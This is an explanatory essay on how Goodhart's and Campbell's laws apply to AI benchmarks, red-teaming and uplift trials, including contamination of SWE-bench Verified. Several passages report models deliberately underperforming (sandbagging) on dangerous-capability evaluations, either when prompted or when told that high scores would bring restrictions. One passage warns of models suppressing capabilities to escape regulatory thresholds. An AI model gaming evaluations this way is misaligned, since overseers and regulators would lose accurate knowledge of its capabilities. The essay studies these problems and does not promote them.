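# How Goodhart's law and Campbell's law apply to AI evaluation formats

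## AI evaluations as compliance targets, and the two laws about measures

An AI evaluation estimates a property of an AI system that nobody can observe directly, such as how well it writes software or how much it would help someone make a weapon. An evaluator gives the system questions or tasks, attacks it with hostile prompts, or watches people work with it, and records the outcome. The score or finding then serves as a proxy for the property. Developers quote it when they launch a product, buyers use it to compare products, and legislators have begun to attach duties to it.

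Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, and Campbell's law, from the study of social programmes, both date from the 1970s and are relevant to that last step. Both are roughly the observation that a measure becomes less trustworthy as people come to act on it.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but cannot see it and so acts on a proxy, M. In their simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and permits anything for which M is at least c. They define a Goodhart effect as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between G and M, and they identify four mechanisms that can cause it. With AI, G might be a model's real ability to find flaws in software, and M the share of planted flaws it finds in a test.

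### Four formats

The most familiar format is the fixed test, or benchmark, in which every model gets the same questions or tasks whenever it is tested. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes a benchmark as a dataset, which pairs each input with a desired output, and a metric, which usually turns the model's answers into a single number. Once a benchmark is built, a computer can run it cheaply without human involvement, so developers can test a model regularly during development to track its progress. People use the number to claim that one model is better than another at a skill such as coding, and increasingly to claim that a model meets some requirement.

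A rotating set is a test whose maintainers replace the items on a schedule or draw them from a larger pool, which they usually keep hidden. They do this to prevent contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues cite LiveBench as one attempt. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists secrecy and randomization among the ways to stop people gaming any measure, and a rotating set can use both. The result is a score for a particular edition of the test or a particular draw of questions. It supports a stronger claim than a score on a fixed test does, that the model can answer questions of this kind that it has not seen before.

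In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail, within a stated scope and budget and without an answer key. Developers use both in-house and outside specialists to do this before a release, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and condense the findings into system cards, the public documents that accompany a new model. A finding is typically an attack that worked, such as a wording that got the model to explain something it should have refused to. Researchers also increasingly quantify these findings. The resulting claim is that an attacker with similar time and tools would not get much out of the system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* objects that the exercise stops once harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a reader could have used it. Reports also rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

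An uplift trial supplies that comparison. Researchers give the same task to people with access to an AI system and to people without it, ideally after assigning them to the two groups at random. In the simplest design the result is a difference, with a margin of error around it:

U = (average performance with AI) − (average performance without AI)

Safety researchers use such trials to test whether a model makes people more able to cause harm, for instance with chemical or biological weapons. Others use them to measure gains in people's ordinary work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement, and U can be zero or negative. In a safety case, a U near zero supports the claim that releasing the model adds little to an existing danger.

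### Who takes part, and what they want

The regulator, a term that here includes legislators and technical standards bodies, wants to know G, but it also wants its rule to look successful. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of what is evidently Goodhart's first-person account of monetary targets, describes how authorities who have set a target may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating it, so that they can claim the policy worked.

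Developers want customers, investors and permission to release, and high scores help with the first two. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks an important marketing tool, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Developers can also influence which tests count. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models this as a firm's effort to change how much weight each benchmark carries, and argues that private incentives produce too many tests that favor their makers and too few independent ones that could distinguish between the best systems.

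The evaluator may be a team inside the developer, a company the developer pays, a university group or a government institute. An outside evaluator presumably wants to get an accurate result and to be let back in next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers give outsiders access to confidential information, they typically use custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and calls for research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

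An evaluator also has a problem if a model's answers depend on what it has been led to expect from the test. This is true even though it is disputed whether models want anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations when told that higher scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

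Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper, examines the troubles that followed a change in British monetary policy in 1971. The Bank had found what looked like a stable relationship between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates. Partly because of this, it gave up direct limits on lending and relied on interest rates instead. Banks, now free to compete, offered depositors much more attractive rates. Money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates would have predicted. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred guide, though it held for narrow money. Goodhart noticed much the same abroad, where the measure that failed most clearly was almost always the one the central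 bank had chosen.

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Calling this a law overstates it, because he based it on a few years of experience in a handful of countries and later described the remark as jocular.

The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes it from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities. This version is easier to remember but less exact, because it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and his reference to a regularity, which was a relationship between two quantities. The distinction between a measure and a relationship matters for AI because a test score can remain an accurate count of correct answers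 after its relationship to ability has broken down.

Manheim notes that Donald Campbell, a social scientist, seems to have had the idea first. Campbell was writing about how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

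Corrupting an indicator and distorting the process it measures are separate kinds of damage, and Campbell illustrated both with the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Officers could delay recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the statistic unreliable. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and one researcher believed that in many cases these included burglaries he had not committed. Such bargains damaged the criminal justice system itself. An AI developer that trains on test questions corrupts the indicator. If it also spends months on whatever the test rewards and neglects what the test leaves out, it distorts the development process, and its models get worse in ways the test doesn't measure.

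Another of Campbell's cases is even closer to AI testing. An education programme in Texarkana paid contractors based on how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors argued that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that one test.

In Goodhart's example, banks responded to a change in the rules, and a relationship that economists had estimated under the old rules no longer held, without anyone having to cheat. Campbell was looking at people who set out to exploit a measure, so Manheim and Garrabrant place his law closest to their adversarial mechanism. The two laws therefore have different implications for anyone writing a standard. Penalties for dishonesty might have stopped the Texarkana contractors, but they would not have helped the Bank of England.

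### Which way the pressure points

An evaluation becomes a compliance target when a legal duty, a certificate or permission to release depends on its result. Campbell used two sets of figures from Chicago to show that trust in a number depends on how it is used. People trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few. This was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while hardly anything political had, until then, depended on the census.

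One current example comes from company practice rather than law. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before deploying its model Claude Mythos Preview internally. The review included checks for whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic was looking, in other words, for scores that were too low. A developer selling skill wants a high score. A developer who must show that a model is not dangerous wants a low score on tests of dangerous skill, few red-team findings, or a trial that measures no uplift. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation the seller has to get M above c, and the other developer has to keep M below it. (Red-teaming is the odd format out, since a customer who wants a robust product and a regulator who fears misuse both welcome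 a short list of findings.)

Compliance can encourage either high or low benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks should help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, which gives developers a reason to score high. Benchmarks should also help identify general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, a classification that developers may prefer to avoid. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model able to suppress its capabilities selectively could stay below the thresholds used for this kind of classification and escape mandatory evaluations or deployment limits.

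Pushing a score down is probably easier than pushing it up. To raise a score without raising the skill, a developer has to train on the questions or close imitations of them, or report the best of many runs. To lower a score, it may be enough to do less. Every capability result depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that bring out a model's best performance, and a developer who elicits half-heartedly gets a reassuring number without having to say anything false. A red team with a tiny budget will find little, and an uplift trial with too few participants may fail to detect a real difference. The claim that scores are easier to lower is an inference from how the formats work, not a finding from a survey of developers' conduct. Campbell had heard rumours of something similar in schools, which were said to give pupils the first of two tests in a way that kept scores down, so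 that the later gains would look larger.

Most of the published evidence concerns inflated scores. In their discussion of gaming, Eriksson and colleagues mostly cover contamination, tuning to the test format and selective reporting, and give sandbagging one paragraph. That paragraph centres on a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when prompted to do so, underperformed on dangerous-capability evaluations while maintaining their results on harmless ones. The researchers also fine-tuned models to hide particular capabilities or to hit a chosen score. A developer could therefore produce a falsely low score of roughly its choosing, though the experiment is not evidence that any developer has done so to escape a rule.

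## Four ways a test score stops tracking what it measures

A score can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. Garrabrant first separated the four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant later divided them into subcategories and gave most of these a small mathematical model. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can occur when a regulator only selects on the score. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in the system that produces the score, and adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims.

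An invented example makes the four easier to compare. A regulator wants to know how well AI models repair software. True skill, G, is normally distributed across all models with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of models lie between 40 and 60. The regulator can see only M, the score on a 100-item test, which differs from G by a random error. The error is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5, and is independent of G. The correlation between M and G is therefore 0.89. The regulator sets the pass mark at 70.

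### Regressional Goodhart

The simplest of the models is the goal plus noise:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

A model with a high score probably has a lot of skill, but it has probably also been lucky, so anyone who picks high scorers picks luck along with skill. How much luck depends on the two spreads. The variance of the scores is 10² + 5² = 125, and skill accounts for 100 of that, or 80%. On average, then, 80% of a model's distance from the mean reflects skill:

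expected G = 50 + 0.8 × (M − 50)

A score of 75 therefore implies an expected skill of 70. The test is unbiased because its errors cancel out over all models, but they don't cancel out among the top scorers alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental effect because every inexact measure produces it.

Measurement error makes pass marks very unreliable. If the pass mark is 70, a model that scores exactly 70 has an expected skill of 66, give or take about 4.5, so there is about an 81% chance that its real skill is below the mark. Of all the models that pass, about 55% are really below it. This happens even with a fairly good test, because only about 2% of models have a skill of 70 or more, while many others are just below 70 and can pass with a little luck. To be 95% sure that a model's real skill is at least 70, a regulator would have to require a score of about 84. The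 same problem affects upper limits. If a rule permits only models that score 30 or less on a test of dangerous skill, a model scoring exactly 30 has an 81% chance of being more dangerous than the rule allows.

Public leaderboards, which rank models by score, have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) treats this as a case of the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the prize. It reports that a top score is inflated by more than the margin by which a new entry typically takes the lead. It proposes adjusting scores for selection and grouping models into tiers when their ranks are too uncertain to separate.

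*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it, as in the formula above. The top scorer remains the best bet, even though its score is too high. The correction requires knowing the average and spread of the population a model comes from, which may be hard to determine for a new model. If the model comes from a much better generation than the one that averaged 50, pulling its score back towards 50 will underrate it.

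### When large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are less rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any decaying exponential function. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the correlation between M and G among the top scores depends strongly on whether the error is heavy-tailed. The proof assumes that the error is independent of G and examines how the correlation changes as the top fraction of scores shrinks.

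With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. In the running example, it drops from 0.89 across all models to about 0.58 among those that pass, and to 0.46 among the top one in a thousand. Stricter selection still helps, because the average skill of the selected models keeps rising.

But suppose the goal, here a model's skill, has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than the normal distribution. Above a certain score, the correlation between score and skill is then exactly zero, and expected skill no longer rises with the score. This happens because the exponential distribution is memoryless: a model that needed a lot of luck to pass the threshold will, on average, exceed it by the same margin as a model that needed only a little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect.

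The relationship can also reverse. Suppose the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the density of errors of size x falls in proportion to x^−β. For a model of skill g that has cleared a high enough bar m, the expected score is

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

Among models that pass, those with lower skill g tend to score higher. If the error follows a power law with β at 4.5 and the bar is 70, a model of skill 65 that passes will score 72 on average, while a model of skill 60 that passes will score 74. The weaker model needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to exceed what was needed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation between score and skill a strong Goodhart effect. As the bar rises, the expected skill of the models that pass first increases, then falls back to what it would be with no selection.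 The effect depends on whether skill or error has the thicker tail. If skill also follows a power law and has the thicker tail, the score becomes a better measure of skill under strict selection.

They also give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing less than about the top 49% may already do harm. At a correlation of 0.99, that threshold falls to 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

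Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached similar results while studying how developers train language models. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal returns to its average without selection as the threshold for accepting cases rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal rises without limit. They also examined two reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and the grades looked mostly light-tailed. They note that a quantity with a finite range cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense.

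A rare but very large error can do the same damage even when scores are percentages, which cannot exceed 100. Suppose that one model in a thousand, whatever its skill, has found a flaw in the scoring program that gives it full marks. Adding this to the running example gives the following averages for the true skill of the models that pass.

| Pass mark | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
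| 70 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| 80 | 76.7 | 71.0 |
| 90 | 84.2 | 55.1 |

A regulator who raises the pass mark from 80 to 90 as a precaution approves much worse models, because about 85% of the models that pass at 90 have exploited the flaw.

The assumption that error is independent of skill is also doubtful for tests. A leaked answer key adds 50 points for a model that would have scored 50, but only 5 for one that would have scored 95. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two cases without this assumption. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selection continues to raise the goal even though the correlation disappears. They call this benign. In the other case, errors are heavy-tailed and largest where the goal is lowest, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. (They reserve "strong" for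 this outcome, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the word for any negative correlation.) The goal falls faster in this case when the tail of the error is thinner, so a thinner tail is not always safer.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this mathematics that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can fully describe the gap between what developers want and what they optimize. The paper argues for a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. Its argument seems weaker for a test with a pass mark, because an evaluator can check the few models with extraordinary scores one at a time for a flaw.

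### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves scores into a range where the relationship that people observed earlier no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speed once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. Someone could have learned the relationship between readings and storm damage perfectly at ordinary speeds and still be wrong about a hurricane. They call this a change of regime, and write it as

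G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

The software test can have the same fault. Suppose its answer key is wrong for the 20 hardest items. A model with a skill below 80 would have missed those items anyway, so its score is unaffected. Above 80, more skill doesn't raise the score. When the test was new, only about one model in 740 was good enough to be affected, and nobody noticed. A few years later, a developer has two models with skills of 82 and 95. Both score 80 on average, so a regulator who prefers the higher scorer is choosing between them at random.

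A change of regime can also occur in what is being measured rather than in the instrument. Wind speed, for example, varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Something similar might happen with software. Among mediocre models, the ones that write good short functions may also cope better with large programs. Excellent models may all find short functions easy, so a test of short functions would no longer show which of them can keep track of a long job.

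Manheim and Garrabrant's other subcategory is model insufficiency, where "model" means the regulator's picture of how M and G are related, not the AI. The relationship is the same everywhere, but the regulator uses a simplified version that is accurate only where there were data. Manheim and Garrabrant write M as G plus a term that is negligible in the observed range. An analyst might fit a straight line to a gentle curve because the two are almost indistinguishable over that range. Results from a few stronger AI models would show the curve, and the analyst could then fix the formula. The broken answer key can't be corrected this way, because no formula can recover a difference that the scores do not contain.

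*Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning. Bayes' rule would in principle help here too, but only if someone already had trustworthy probabilities for what might happen outside the observed range.

### Causal Goodhart

So far the regulator has only chosen among existing models. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the system and the action changes the relationship between M and G. For example, a power company that picks a site from wind measurements and then covers it with windmills will slow the wind it measured. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the company understood the relationship perfectly beforehand.

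They distinguish three places to intervene. One is a shared cause of the measure and the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in exam technique raises their marks on two tests, but marks on one test then predict marks on the other less well, because differences in technique were part of the reason the marks were correlated. Maximising a shared cause may do some good, but the measure then tracks the goal less closely.

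In other cases, the goal affects the measure through an intermediate step. For example, a model that is better at repairing software might score higher because it first writes a better plan. If skill affects the score only through the plan, and the evaluator gives every model the same excellent plan, scores rise but no longer depend on skill.

The most direct intervention is to change the measure itself, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who alters grades. The same thing happens to an AI test when its items and answers get into a model's training data. Suppose this adds 8 points to the model's score without improving its skill. A score of 75 then implies an expected skill of about 64 instead of 70. If the model scores exactly 70, the chance that its skill is below the pass mark rises from 81% to 99%. This can happen without cheating, because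 developers collect vast amounts of training data from the web, which may include the test items.

Manheim and Garrabrant show that a regulator who overlooks a cause of the score, but only selects on the score and doesn't intervene, gets a worse regressional or extremal effect instead of a causal one. Selecting for high scores also selects for leaks, so for this regulator a leak acts as another source of luck. If one model in ten has the 8-point leak by chance, about 30% of the models that score 75 have it.

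Strictly, their causal category covers actions by the regulator, the party using the measure to pursue the goal. A developer that uses a test to steer its own training is a regulator in this sense and can fool itself. When it submits the resulting score to a government, it becomes a second party.

### Adversarial Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the cases involving a second party by whether the regulator has given that party an incentive. They call the case without an incentive adversarial misalignment. An agent knows which measure the regulator will select on, and it makes its own selection first so that the regulator's choice will serve the agent. In their model, the measure is the regulator's goal plus an error, X, and the agent looks for cases in which X and the agent's own goal are both high. The regulator then picks high scores, gets high values of X, and so delivers what the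 agent wanted. For instance, a developer that mainly wants to sell cheap models could submit only the cheap ones that happen to do well on the test.

They place Campbell's law here, although the Texarkana contractors had an incentive, and effects caused by incentives have their own class, the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In a normal cobra effect, the agent responds to the reward by changing some cause of the measure that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. The contractors did this by teaching the answers, and a developer does it by deliberately training on leaked test items. An evaluation used as a compliance target always comes with an incentive, so most adversarial effects on it should be cobra effects in this sense.

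In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among results, without changing the system. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally skilled versions of a model, tests each one and submits the best score. If the errors in the scores are independent, the best score will on average be about 9 points above the true skill. A developer whose models have a skill of 62 has about a 5% chance of passing with one version and about a 68% chance with 20. The versions would probably share some of their error if tested on identical items, which would reduce the 9-point gain. If they share half of the error variance, the gain falls to between 6 and 7 points.

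The luck in this example is ordinary regressional error that the developer has collected on purpose. The Bayesian correction fails here because it assumes that the error averages zero. A regulator who applied it to a submitted score of 75 would still estimate a skill of 70, when the right figure is roughly 65. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an agent can work through any of the other mechanisms, by making regressional error worse, pushing scores into an extreme range or intervening on causes. The agent may by now be the AI itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) sorted its results by the same taxonomy but set adversarial effects aside, because the models of the time were too weak to produce them.

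### Telling the mechanisms apart

The remedies differ, so an evaluator who suspects a score needs to identify the mechanism behind it. The simplest check is to retest the model on fresh items of the same difficulty. In the running example, a model that scored 75 will on average score 70 if only ordinary luck was involved, about 65 if the developer submitted the best of 20, and about 64 if there was a leak. A lower second score therefore does not prove misconduct. One model is also not enough to identify the mechanism, because its second score will typically differ from the predicted one by 6 or 7 points. To distinguish a leak from luck, the evaluator would need roughly nine models that might have seen the items and nine that could not have, perhaps because their training ended before the test existed. An evaluator can detect a broken answer key by repairing it, which raises the scores of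 the strongest models, but fresh items with the same fault would hide the problem again.

Causal Goodhart appears when people act to raise scores, but not when they only select models that already score well, so an experiment can separate it from the effects of selection. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with the suspect material and one without, and give both the test and an otherwise unrelated task that needs the same skill. If the material raises only the test score, it does so without improving the skill, whereas if it raises both scores, the model has learned something useful and the higher test score is deserved.

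A second, independent measure of skill helps to detect extremal effects. When test scores are plotted against it, they scatter evenly around a straight line if they have only regressional error, but an extremal effect bends the line or flattens it at the top. The second measure must be independent because two measures with the same items or the same judge can agree as a result of shared errors, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety. Disagreement can also mislead if the second measure is noisy.

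The natural test for adversarial effects is to remove the incentive and see whether the score changes. An evaluator could choose one of the developer's 20 versions at random, or test a product already on sale when nothing depends on the result. The experiments mentioned earlier did the reverse and added an incentive, by telling a model that a high score would lead to restrictions. Ulurmak and Kurban would abandon an adversarial explanation if the difference in scores disappeared after researchers accounted for misunderstood prompts, ordinary differences between the two sets of tasks, and evaluator mistakes.

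They also offer a table of what each variant might look like in practice. Its evaluation side, slightly simplified, is as follows.

| Variant | Possible proxy | What it stands for | Possible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Patterns in the items, cues in the format | Genuine competence | Scores change with the format of the prompt |
| Extremal | Scores on a leaderboard where the best models are nearly tied | Competence on unfamiliar tasks | Models fit the benchmark too closely |
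| Causal | Accidental structure in the benchmark | Quality of reasoning | Longer answers, style preferred to substance |
| Adversarial | Behavior from a model that recognizes a test or underperforms on purpose | Safe and truthful behavior in use | Models game evaluations |

Ulurmak and Kurban call these candidate analogues, not diagnoses, because the same symptom can have different causes. The symptom in their regressional row, a score that changes with the prompt's format, might reflect noise. It could equally result from a developer training its model on the test's usual format, which would make the problem causal or adversarial.

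They therefore grade the evidence for a Goodhart effect in four levels. The lowest is a measurement symptom, such as a score that drops on fresh items. A selection association links the symptom to repeated selection, for example if the drop is largest for models whose developers used the test to choose between versions. For an intervention result, researchers change the suspected cause and measure both the proxy and the goal, as in the experiment with two copies of a model. A mechanistic account must also explain how the change affects behavior, for instance by showing that the model recalls memorized answers, and survive tests of rival explanations. Ulurmak and Kurban allow causal language only for intervention results and mechanistic accounts. They place their own comparison of ten models mainly in the two lower levels.

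They also ask researchers to state beforehand what evidence would disprove the claim that a model's score no longer tracks its skill. An improvement that reappears on hidden items, under other testing conditions and on outside tasks would count against that claim. Without such a rule, anyone could blame every disappointing score on Goodhart's law.

### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, argues that regressional Goodhart is not what Goodhart meant. Tall people are better at basketball on average, and a coach who picks players by height alone will miss the best ones, but the relationship has not collapsed, because height is no worse a guide among the very tall than it was before. Likewise, in the running example, each additional point of score is worth 0.8 points of expected skill at 75, just as it is at 55. The objection seems right about the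 history, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

The category is still useful in practice. A regulator deals only with models near or above the pass mark, and among those that pass, the correlation does fall, from 0.89 to 0.58. The post mentions in passing that a restricted range lowers correlations, but suggests this was probably not the point. Evaluators also need to know how much regressional error to expect before they look for other causes. If they don't know that a score of 75 should fall to 70 on a retest, they will mistake the fall for evidence of a leak.

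The post accepts the adversarial class but finds it much broader than the others and suggests subdividing it. Its author had earlier objected that the class is defined by agents while the regressional and extremal classes are defined by statistics, but now thinks such a mixture is probably the best anyone can do. The classes also overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their varieties often occur together. For example, submitting the best of 20 versions has an adversarial motive but works through a regressional mechanism, and a deliberate leak is both adversarial and causal.

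The best reply is *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), which divides the broad class into accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering (feeding another party false or selected information), and goal co-option (taking over another party's system or aims directly). In a comment under the forum post, Manheim added that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view the overlap is to be expected, because "regressional" and "causal" describe how a score went wrong, while "adversarial" describes why somebody made it go wrong.

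Accidental steering also shows that a second party can make a measure fail without being hostile. In Manheim's model, a measure tracks its goal up to some level a, and beyond that the relationship reverses. Several agents each push the measure by less than a, which would be harmless alone, but their combined push takes it past a. Developers could make a shared test unreliable in this way if each tuned its models to it only a little and published what it had learned.

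In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes sorting failures by the optimizer's mistake instead. The optimizer can be wrong about which variables affect which (causal Goodhart), about the shape of an effect (extremal Goodhart), or about the distribution of the random part. Adversarial Goodhart is no longer a separate category and becomes a case in which the environment has changed since the optimizer studied it. This typology is tidier, and it explains why a correction for random noise fails when an opponent has chosen the noise. But it leaves out the distinction between accident and intent, which is useful to someone writing a standard. A developer that trained on leaked test items by accident changed the environment in the same way as one that did so deliberately, but the threat of a penalty would have stopped only the deliberate one.

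## Fixed tests

A fixed test usually goes wrong in stages, each with a different mechanism. People first use its scores to choose between models. Developers then tune their models to it, its questions and answers leak into training data, and eventually scores are so high that the ranking of models depends on faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, went through all these stages in 18 months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

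SWE-bench, the benchmark it was drawn from, dates from 2023. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the project's programmers dealt with the problem, and writes a change. The change must pass a set of automated tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the problem is solved, and others check that everything else still works. Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500.

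### Choosing between models

Once scores are public, people use them to choose models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers who had come to use outside benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. If nobody has yet tuned a model to the test, the main danger at this stage is regressional. On 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of repair jobs. A comparison between two models is somewhat more precise because both face the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

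*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) presents a test of 899 questions and reports that gaps of less than about two points between models cannot be distinguished from chance. The order of the models was much more stable. The top model stayed first in 94% of trials that used a random half of the questions.

Which questions a test includes can matter more than how many. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) searched five benchmarks for questions on which one family of models did unexpectedly well or badly, given its overall ability. They then ranked the models again using only the questions with little of this bias. The overall rankings barely changed, but in four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the cross-family pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped places. That was 17 to 29 percentage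 points more than with a typical random selection of questions. No family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks, so a developer could not count on this bias, but it could determine whether a model reaches a pass mark.

Errors of this size are a reason to distrust narrow leads. They don't explain why a test that worked in 2024 would stop working in 2026, because selection alone doesn't make the test's questions worse.

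### Practising for the test

Developers also use tests to decide how to train their models. Training on exercises of the same kind and format as a test can raise a model's score, even without the test's own questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much differences in this preparation distort comparisons between models. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.52 overall and only 0.55 even among mathematics tests.

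The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice examples before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, and to 0.84 among the mathematics tests, with improvement in 274 of the 276 pairs. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in how well earlier training had prepared each model for each test. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for the best systems. A buyer who wants to use a model as sold may also care more about its score before the extra training.

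*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) gives an idea of how many points preparation can add to a benchmark score. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model for mathematics, that other researchers had trained further to reason better beat the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel trained all the models on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding each model for giving whichever answer it gave most often. After this training, the gap almost disappeared. To check that the models had not merely adapted to those particular questions, Wang and Heckel repeated the training with half the questions held back, and the models did almost equally well on both halves.

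This is causal Goodhart, because practice raised scores mostly without improving the ability to reason. But some of the 27 points were real, since versions trained on the answers of a much stronger model kept an advantage after all the models had practised. The practice may also have taught the original model some reasoning. If so, the earlier researchers' training could have done the same, and the equal scores at the end would not rule that out.

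### Leaks into training data

SWE-bench tasks are especially exposed to contamination because they come from public projects whose code many AI developers train on. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports noticing contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added edit_only in about version 4.1.

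Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task test. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A leak of this size would be enough to explain the whole rise, but memorization may have caused only part of it, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI then looked for leaks systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description and solution of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further check on the worst cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recite both when given only a task's identification number.

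This is good evidence that contamination was widespread among developers. It is little help in estimating how much contamination raised scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected. A model that had seen a solution may also have been able to solve the task without it.

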